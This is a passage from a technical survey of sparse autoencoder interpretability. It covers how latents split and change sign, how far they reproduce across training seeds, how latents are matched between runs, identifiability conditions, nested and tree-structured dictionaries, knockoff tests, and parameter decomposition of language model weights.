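The medical latent is positively associated with being easy to read, and the abstract latent is negatively associated with it. Using the medical latent to find easy texts would give the wrong answer for 35 percent of the texts it covers, most of them abstracts. The size of the negative association also depends on whether the regression includes the leaflet latent. The abstract latent's weight is −30 points on its own and −10 when the leaflet latent is added, because the comparison group no longer includes the leaflets.

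The two narrow latents cannot both be negative here. The medical texts consist of the leaflets and the abstracts, so their difference from the non-medical texts is an average of the other two differences:

$$\tfrac12(+40) + \tfrac12(-10) = +15.$$

If both differences were negative, their average would be negative too. The same holds when one compares each latent with all the texts where it is inactive. If the leaflets and the abstracts were both harder than the average text, medical texts as a whole would be too.

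Simpson's paradox is not subject to this restriction because it divides both sides of the comparison. In the kidney-stone data, each treatment had patients with small stones and patients with large ones. Splitting the medical latent divides only the medical texts and leaves the non-medical texts undivided. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates the case where every subgroup has the opposite trend to the overall one from the case where the subgroups differ and only some have the opposite trend. A split latent can produce only the second. It cannot even produce the weaker "amalgamation paradox" described in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025), where the overall association is stronger or weaker than in every subgroup, because an average lies between the numbers it is made from.

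A full reversal requires holding another latent fixed. Suppose the larger dictionary also has a new latent that is active on texts with short sentences. The same 300 texts could be distributed like this.

| Easy texts | Short sentences | Longer sentences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets | 89 of 95 (94%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 90 of 100 |
| Abstracts | 18 of 20 (90%) | 22 of 80 (28%) | 40 of 100 |
| Non-medical texts | 24 of 25 (96%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 50 of 100 |

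Among texts with short sentences, and among texts with longer ones, both kinds of medical text are harder than the non-medical texts. Both narrow latents are therefore now negative, while the original medical latent was positive. The new latent causes the full reversal even without the split, since an unsplit medical latent would also be negative with sentence length held fixed (93 against 96 percent, and 27 against 35). Larger dictionaries both add novel latents and split old ones, so both kinds of sign change could occur when moving from a small SAE to a large one. A limited search found no study that measures how often either happens with real latents.

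The comparison with regression has a more basic limitation. Adding stone size to the kidney-stone equation changes the treatment's weight but not the record of who had which treatment. A larger SAE learns all its reading and writing vectors again, so the medical latent may no longer exist, in which case there is no weight whose sign could flip. Someone first has to decide whether the leaflet and abstract latents came from the medical one, and tests based on writing vectors can give a different answer from tests based on when the latents fire.

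Stitching is closer to regression because it keeps the old latents and adds new ones. But it also leaves the old latents' values unchanged, so adding a copy of a latent raised the error in the example with (1, 0). A regression would have divided the value between the two copies and left the error at zero. Reproducing the regression case with an SAE would require keeping the smaller dictionary's writing vectors, adding those of the new latents, and solving for all the values together on every activation.

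## What comes back when a dictionary is trained again

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. When it is trained again with another seed, many latents come back but many others don't, including some with convincing labels. If each latent corresponded to one definite property of the network, both runs should produce the same latents.

### Matching the latents of two runs

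The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the next. Researchers therefore match latents before comparing them, usually by the cosine between their writing vectors. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first run with the most similar latent in the second. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total cosine. Suppose the first run has latents A and B, and the second has C and D, with these cosines.

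| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with C, so both appear to have come back, although the second run has only one latent like them. One-to-one matching pairs A with C and B with D, because those similarities have a higher total (0.9 + 0.2) than A with D and B with C (0.1 + 0.8). B then counts as missing because its similarity to D is only 0.2, even if C covers everything that A and B covered together.

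The two methods rarely disagree this much in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a 98 percent overlap between the sets of latents that each method counts as found again. But one-to-one matching is much slower. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, needed eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory to match two SAEs with 131,000 latents each.

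Most studies count a latent as found again if its cosine with a latent from another run is at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in a large space almost never have a cosine that high, but the threshold still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The results also depend on which vectors have to match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, and 48 percent of the latents had a neighbour above 0.7 in another run. Only 1.7 percent met a stricter test that required the reading vectors and the writing vectors to give the same one-to-one match, with both cosines above 0.7.

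Cosines can also mislead when the average activation is far from zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, into clusters. The cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after the overall average was subtracted. If writing vectors stay close to such an average, they will look similar whatever they represent.

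### How many latents return

The best-known measurement uses the strict test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Two runs shared 42 percent of their latents, though EleutherAI's earlier report on this work gave 53 percent. With nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs they trained.

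Larger dictionaries tended to have a smaller share of their latents in common between training runs. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents had only 30 percent in common. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five training runs of a 15-latent dictionary had 93 percent in common on average, although by a looser test. But size doesn't always have this effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents and measured the share of latents that reappeared in at most 5 percent of other runs. In one layer of Pythia-160M, this share rose from 6 percent in the smaller dictionary to 47 percent in the larger one, while in an early layer of GPT-2 it fell from 22 to 9 percent.

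Latents that fire more often also tend to match more closely between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, matched latents between runs on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. The relation is loose, however, since Paulo and Belrose found many latents that fired often but had no counterpart.

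One explanation is that an SAE learns the most common concepts first and uses any remaining latents for rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive this from the assumption that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. If they are right, common latents should come back even when the training text changes. They trained SAEs on five collections of text, using two models that turn whole texts into vectors, and found that pairs of SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. This supports a common core, but much of each dictionary still depended on the text.

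### Latents that nearly always or almost never return

A dictionary can have the same average reliability whether all its latents are moderately reliable or some are reliable and others are not. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents on each token, here 64. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs.

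Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. They found that 52 percent of the latents were stable, 10 percent were unstable, and 38 percent fell in between. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The proportions also depended on the design of the SAE.

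| SAE design | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

The SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible but had the worst reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose also found them more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over every latent, and their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. Brzozowski and Chung say the studies may also have had different numbers of dead latents, which never fire. The ranking of designs may therefore depend partly on which latents one counts.

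Unstable latents had less effect on the model than stable ones. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing the unstable latents still changed the reconstruction only slightly and made next-token predictions only a little worse, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. This test measures average effects over ordinary text, so it could miss an unstable latent that matters a great deal in a few unusual cases.

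A language model's labels for unstable latents tended to describe the form of words, such as words that start with "Tor". Its labels for stable latents more often described use or meaning, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among labels that predicted activations reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent. Given only the text of 100 labels, GPT-5 sorted them into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

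Although many of these labels concern spelling, Paulo and Belrose found evidence against absorption as the main cause of the differences between runs. EleutherAI's first report had suggested that different runs could absorb different words into narrower latents, as "short" was absorbed from "starts with S", and still reach a similar loss. But raising $k$ and training for less time, which both tend to reduce absorption, also reduced the overlap between runs.

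### The same plane with different labels

Two runs can describe the same part of the activation space with different directions, just as rotating a layer's coordinates gives a different description of the same activations. For example, suppose two runs each have two latents. The first run's writing vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second run's are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

| Text | Activation | Values in the first run | Values in the second run |
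|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | (4, 3) | 4 and 3 | 5 and 0 |
| Football report | (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Report on a football club's lawsuit | (2, 4) | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |

Both pairs span the plane and rebuild every activation exactly. For example, $4(0.8, 0.6) + 2(-0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4)$. In the table, each run has five nonzero values that add up to 18, so neither an L1 penalty nor a limit on active latents favours either pair.

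The labels would be different, though. In both runs, one latent is on for all three texts. The other is on only for texts about law in the first run and only for texts about football in the second, so a researcher would report a law latent from the first dictionary and a football latent from the second.

Matching by cosine would not reveal the difference. It pairs the first run's law latent with the second run's general latent, and the first run's general latent with the second run's football latent. Each pair has a cosine of 0.8, so both of the first run's latents would count as found again. With more dimensions, the match can fail completely. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular directions can span the same space even though every direction in one set has a cosine of only ½ or −½ with every direction in the other.

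Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such a shared space in GPT-2. They estimated how many dimensions the writing vectors effectively fill, using equal numbers of stable and unstable latents. The unstable ones filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 620. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as their own. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59 percent of the squared length of a typical vector, so the close agreement between runs is better evidence of a shared space than the amount captured.

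An experiment with artificial data illustrates how this could happen. The data were built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were random, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs learned the 80 random directions almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and matched the true directions poorly, although the plane they spanned was far more consistent across runs than expected by chance. SAEs may also learn different latents in different runs for concepts that lie along a curve, such as the hours of the day.

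In this artificial data, the 20 directions were as real as the other 80, and Gerasimov and colleagues could partly recover them. They took activations on which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted what the other latents contributed, and clustered the remainders. An unstable latent can therefore be a poor description of a definite concept. But the method requires knowing how many concepts to look for, and although the simulation shows that a crowded plane can cause instability, it doesn't show that this happens in GPT-2.

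### Building a dictionary from several runs

One practical use of repeated training is to keep the latents that return. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that had reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. An SAE initialized with the latents that had reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same training.

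The pooled dictionary also had slightly better labels, with an average score of 0.85 instead of 0.82, and its best single latents were slightly better probes. It did a little worse on two tests of removing concepts from a model.

In one of these dictionaries, every starting latent had reappeared in at least roughly 30 percent of runs. Further training changed some of these latents into less reproducible ones, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

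### Latents in crowded regions

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to predict from one run which latents will return. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's writing vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return. Crowding separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency. Combining six measurements raised the AUROC to 0.87.

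Latents in crowded regions had matches in other runs more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. An isolated direction seems hard to replace, so every run should have to find it, while a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. The shared subspace suggests a possible explanation, which is that in a crowded region, another run is likely to have some latent with a cosine above 0.7, even if it represents something else, just as the law latent matched a general one.

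Matched latents tend to fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while for the second-closest candidate it was at most 0.03. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Most of these matches are therefore genuine, and the loose threshold doesn't explain the result.

Both findings can be true, because they describe different properties. A 450-dimensional subspace has enough room for unstable latents to share it and still be far apart. But the crowding result is a reason to doubt that GPT-2 resembles the artificial data. In the artificial data, the unstable latents were the crowded ones, with 20 directions in a single plane, whereas in Pythia, and less clearly in GPT-2, they were more often isolated. Measuring both properties on the same set of SAEs would show whether unstable latents are spread thinly through the shared subspace, but no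 one has done this yet.

### Should consistency be a requirement?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same recommendation. If runs are inconsistent, others may be unable to replicate a finding about a latent, and researchers have to relabel the latents whenever they retrain the SAE. Consistency matters even more if the training text is private, because outsiders then cannot check the labels against it.

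Song and colleagues propose measuring consistency by finding the best one-to-one matching between the latents of two trained dictionaries and averaging the absolute cosine of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable, although they had chosen the settings of each design to maximise it. Matched latents with higher cosines also had more similar labels. When a language model rated label similarity from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine of about 0.1.

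Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical. Given the instability, they think an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful division has more scientific value if it is stable. They accept that one run may be enough for exploratory work, but not for claims about causes or safety. Some researchers would rather study circuits, which are larger mechanisms formed by several units. Song and colleagues answer that a circuit made of unstable latents is hard to verify too.

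A low score between runs does not always mean that the latents are wrong. In one simulation, SAEs with 160 latents learned data built from 80 directions. The latents matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched the latents of other runs with an average of only 0.77. With twice as many latents as it needed, an SAE could represent the same direction in several nearly equivalent ways, and different runs learned different ones.

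The score can also rise without the latents becoming more trustworthy, for example when every run starts from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung found that published tests of archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from typical activations, had done this. When they started the runs from different random dictionaries, the archetypal SAEs agreed less across runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did. Duplicate directions can also raise the score. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a vision-model dictionary with 9,270 duplicate directions scored 0.84 on one consistency measure, while one with a single duplicate scored 0.78.

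Another way to raise the share of latents that come back is to have fewer of them. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a small language model. Among latents still in use, the share that were strictly matched rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. At one setting, the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384 latents in use. These steered the model successfully 13 percent of the time instead of 6 percent, so the smaller dictionary may well be an improvement. But it is unclear whether an SAE trained with 1,699 latents from the start would have done as well.

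A plausible label doesn't show that a latent will reappear when the dictionary is trained again. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted with 87 percent accuracy which texts activate it, but its match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the latents still received high-scoring labels, but few of them were stable across seeds.

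A latent can reappear in every run without the network using it, because an SAE learns to rebuild activations whether or not a later layer reads them. Matched latents can also have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed latents from two vision models, then separately removed their matches from another run. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the output differed by at most half the size of the first change. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed.

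In the combination with the lowest share, 512 of the 2,560 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their reading and their writing vectors, but 208 of these still failed. Latents with similar directions can fire differently. Two latents that pass have similar effects, but both effects may be very small, because Li measures the difference relative to the size of the first effect.

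## Methods meant to give units a fixed meaning

A latent can change from one training run to the next because many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. To narrow the choice, some researchers look for conditions under which only one dictionary fits, or decide in advance how broad and narrow latents relate. Others test whether a latent still carries information once the rest are known, or decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

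### When a sparse description is unique

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to trivial changes such as reordering. In the simplest version of the problem, the dictionary $D$ is known, and the question is whether one activation can have two descriptions, each with at most $k$ active latents.

Suppose it has two, $z$ and $z'$, so that $Dz = Dz'$. Their difference $u = z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $Du = 0$. Descriptions are therefore unique if no such $u$ exists, apart from a list of zeros. The restricted isometry property, a classical condition from signal processing, guarantees this with a margin. It requires

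$$(1-\delta)\|u\|^2 \le \|Du\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|u\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1 and every $u$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Any $2k$ latents are then close enough to perpendicular that a small error in the activation cannot change the description much.

The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the first section, scaled to length 1, meet this condition for $k=1$. No two of them are parallel, and the smallest possible $\delta$ is 0.71. For $k=2$ the condition covers all three at once, and it fails because one is a weighted sum of the other two. This is why (3, 2) had three descriptions with two active directions each.

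For an SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, checking the property would mean testing every set of 80 latents, which is infeasible. A simpler condition uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two writing vectors. Descriptions that use at most $k$ latents are unique if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, which for $k=40$ means a coherence below 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so no dictionary of this size can meet this condition. The restricted isometry property is less strict and might still hold.

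If the dictionary also has to be learned, the data must meet further conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires that each latent occur in more than one combination and that no two latents always occur together. Within each combination, the values must also vary independently enough to fill a $k$-dimensional region. For example, if "blue" and "square" always had equal strength when they occurred together, blue squares would lie on a single line and would not determine two directions.

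### Why sparse autoencoders break the conditions

SAEs differ from the classical setting in three respects. First, most allow only positive values, so a concept that can vary in both directions needs two latents with nearly opposite writing vectors. The absolute cosine between these vectors is close to 1, which puts coherence near its worst possible value. Second, nothing in the training objective keeps the other writing vectors apart. Third, the classical results assume that a solver finds the best sparse description of each activation, but an SAE's one-pass encoder only approximates it.

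Learning the same dictionary every time would not be enough to fix what each latent means. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs every activation equally well with different latents active. Their proof uses four latents in one plane, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is exactly 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, but also exactly √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both sums use two latents, so training an SAE only to limit the number of active latents does not determine which sum it uses.

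Their remedy makes one change for each problem. Latents may take negative values, and the SAE keeps the $k$ values that are largest in size. The encoder corrects itself over five steps instead of making one pass. Finally, a penalty discourages overlap between latents that respond to the same input. For a set $S$ of latents, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2,$$

where $S$ contains the $2k$ latents with the largest values before the SAE discards the smaller ones. This approximates the restricted isometry property on combinations that occur in the data and ignores the rest.

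Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs satisfy this weaker property and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and latent values agree up to order and sign, with any remaining disagreement shrinking to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, they formalized the argument in the proof checker Lean and found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak. It required only one sufficiently varied batch of values for each combination of latents. The corrected assumption, that the values fill out a region, ensures that such a batch exists even among inputs that share a combination of latents in the second SAE as well.

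The remedy works almost perfectly on artificial data made by combining 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. For each input, the researchers divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. This overlap averaged 0.11 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.997 with all three changes. When the true directions came in clusters, the changes raised it from 0.15 to 0.87.

Real activations gave a less favourable result. The table shows the averages for Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to length 1.

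| SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active latents between runs | Cosine of matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| With negative values and the penalty | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

By these measures, no version improved on TopK in both reconstruction and reproducibility, and the same was true for a vision model. On Pythia, the full version made the latents' numerical values more similar between runs, but the sets of active latents less similar. The penalty helped when a separate algorithm computed the sparse descriptions from the learned dictionaries, raising the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47, but the SAE's own encoder became less consistent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main obstacle. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at these error levels, since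 it becomes tight only when reconstruction is nearly perfect.

Most of the gain in reproducibility on Pythia came from allowing latents to take negative values, which also changes what a latent can mean. A latent with a value of −2 may represent the opposite of its label, or it may cancel part of another latent's contribution.

### Dictionaries nested inside one another

Even a unique dictionary could contain a latent for "starts with S" that stays off on "short", because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty at no cost in reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs add such a cost. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the training rule. The latents have a fixed order, the researcher chooses group sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, and training minimises

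$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a-\hat a_{m_i}\|^2,$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. The earliest latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves and also work together with the later ones.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the second. As before, the activation for the word "short" is $f_1+f_2$, the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the "starts with S" latent is on, the first reconstruction lacks only $f_2$ and has a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" latent, the first reconstruction lacks both directions and the error is 2.

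According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had much less absorption, splitting and combination of latents than other designs in a standard benchmark. They ranked at or near the top in probing and in removing concepts, and continued to perform well as the dictionary grew. However, training requires more computation because it involves several reconstructions, and it does not ensure that two runs learn the same latents.

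The meaning of the early latents also depends on the group sizes. The first group is in effect a small SAE, so one would expect it to hedge. The later latents do not fully prevent this, because the first reconstruction cannot use them. Moving the boundary between groups would change which concepts the early latents mix.

Martin-Linares and Ling try to stabilize the early latents by passing them from one training run to the next. After each run, they estimate how much each latent in the smallest reconstruction contributes to the model's next-token predictions, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the total. The next run starts with these latents' reading vectors and keeps them fixed, but relearns everything else, including their writing vectors. They did seven runs with about 65,000 latents each, and 197 latents were selected after both of the last two. New SAEs built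 around these 197 latents did better on several benchmark measures.

The core's stability is partly built in, because a frozen reading vector stays the same in the next run. Repeated selection shows that the latents stayed useful while the rest of the dictionary changed, but not that an independent run would find them. Freezing the reading vector also doesn't fix a latent's effect, since the writing vector can still change, as in the example with partial derivatives.

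### Dictionaries arranged as a tree

A Matryoshka SAE favours broad latents early in the list but does not record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each narrow latent to a parent and sets its value to zero whenever the parent is off. For example, a "labrador" latent with the parent "dog" can be active only when "dog" is. Dorrell's condition excludes this pair from an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty. Ordinary training would therefore undo the pairing, so the Tree SAE has to enforce it by rule.

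The latents come in two or four levels, and the loss again adds up the errors of successively larger reconstructions. This encourages the writing vectors of parent and child to combine into the direction of the narrow concept. If the tree were fixed at the start, many latents would be stuck under parents that seldom fire, so the method moves latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents where the remaining error is large.

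Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. These SAEs showed about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and clearly less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. More of their parent-child pairs also passed the researchers' probe-based test of whether two latents are related. Children of the same parent were rarely active together, with an average overlap below 3 percent, so they seem to cover different cases. However, the method left many latents unused, and some parent-child pairs were still unrelated in meaning.

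In a tree, a narrow latent's dependence on its parent is at least explicit. The value of the "labrador" latent, for example, also depends on "dog" being active. But each latent has only one parent, and many concepts belong to several broader ones. Einstein was both a physicist and a German, so a latent for Einstein could reasonably end up under "physicist" in one run and "German" in another.

### Testing a latent against the others

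A researcher can also keep the dictionary fixed and test whether a latent adds information about some outcome beyond what the other latents provide. Regression weights address this question, but with hundreds of latents, some weights will be large by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the share of false discoveries.

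The method creates an artificial copy of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and swapping any latent with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the latents unchanged. Given the originals, the copies contain no further information about the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from originals and copies together, and each latent gets the score

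$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the others, its copy is an equally good predictor, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many of the scores above $t$ are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 percent, the method selects latents above the smallest $t$ for which

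$$\frac{1+\text{number of scores at or below }-t}{\text{number of scores at or above }t}\le 0.1.$$

Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations among all the latents would have needed far more data, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. The test selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. By the rule above, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

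The paper concludes that the other 383 latents contain noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow. In the standard theory of knockoffs, a latent is null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other latents are known. If a dictionary contained two identical latents for "terrible", both would be null, however well they predicted a bad review, because neither adds anything to the other. A classical suppressor, by contrast, counts as a true discovery even though it does not predict the outcome on its own, because it adds information when combined with other latents. The test may also have missed some useful latents because it had too little data.

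The result therefore depends on which latents are included in the test. Splitting or duplicating a latent could make it fail, and removing similar latents could make it pass. Each latent was tested alongside only 511 of the other 32,767. The guarantee also assumes that the copies have the right distribution, but they were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the latents' estimated correlations. One of the highest-scoring latents is active on 5 percent of the sentences and zero on the rest, while a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. Such a copy is easy to tell from the original, so the true share of false discoveries could be higher than 10 percent.

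### Taking apart the weights

All of these methods describe activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Parameter decomposition describes the weights that perform them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A piece reads its input $x$ with the vector $v_c$ and writes $(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$, so it has a reading vector and a writing vector, as a latent does. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns.

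Adversarial parameter decomposition trains its pieces so that only a few are necessary for any given token. A separate network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each token, from 0 (the piece can be removed) to 1 (it must be kept). To test these estimates, the method multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. An unnecessary piece may therefore be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between, in any combination with the others. Trying every combination is impossible, so the method tries random ones and adversarial ones, which it finds by searching for the combination that changes the predictions most.

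A weaker test would remove all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once, which would allow a kind of splitting. Suppose part of a network simply copies a two-dimensional input, which takes two pieces, one for each axis. A decomposition could instead use three pieces that each read and write along their own direction, with the directions 60 degrees apart. If every input lies along one of the three directions, one piece is enough for each input, and the description looks sparser than the correct one.

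The input (1, 0) lies along the first of the three directions, so only the first piece should be necessary. The output should be (1, 0) regardless of which other pieces are on.

| Pieces switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) |
| First and second | (1.25, 0.43) |
| First and third | (1.25, −0.43) |
| All three | (1.5, 0) |

Only the first row is right, so the split decomposition fails the stricter test. The original two pieces pass it because the second piece reads 0 from this input, so turning it on or off makes no difference. In the extreme case, a decomposition could have one piece for every training example, like a lookup table. It would pass the weaker test perfectly without describing how the network works.

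The stricter test also counts two pieces as necessary when their effects on the output cancel, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not. An SAE's objective has no equivalent requirement, since an inactive latent contributes zero and training doesn't test what would happen if it were active.

### The same number of pieces, but different pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their main decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 205 on a typical token. To test for splitting, they repeated the decomposition with room for half, twice and four times as many pieces, and counted those active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every size, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. But in transcoders trained on the same model, the number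 of live latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition of a language model can stop splitting. The number of pieces did not grow even though part of the loss encourages the method to break up pieces that are often active. But the smallest decomposition already had room for more than twice as many pieces as it used, so the experiment does not show what happens when there is room for too few, which is when SAEs hedge.

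The number of units can also stay constant while the units themselves change. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions from different seeds and measured, for each unit in one run, its highest cosine similarity with any unit in the other.

| Units | Average highest cosine between runs |
|---|---|
| Pieces, writing vectors | 0.48 |
| Pieces, reading vectors | 0.52 |
| Pieces, both vectors combined | 0.28 |
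| Transcoder latents, trained to preserve the model's output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder latents, trained in the usual way to imitate each layer | 0.81 |

Before training, the pieces averaged 0.13 for each vector separately and 0.01 for both combined, so the runs agree much better than chance, but still much less than ordinary transcoders do. The low agreement also undermines another comparison in the paper, because pieces that rarely match anything in another run will rarely have two matches. In that comparison, only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent of latents for transcoders of two sizes.

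In the copying example, the number of pieces can be fixed while the pieces themselves vary. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a valid pair, but so does any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, neither the stricter test nor the preference for few necessary pieces selects one pair. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may well have many equally faithful decompositions, and consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. If so, a researcher could trust a piece as part of one correct description but could not call it the network's own unit.

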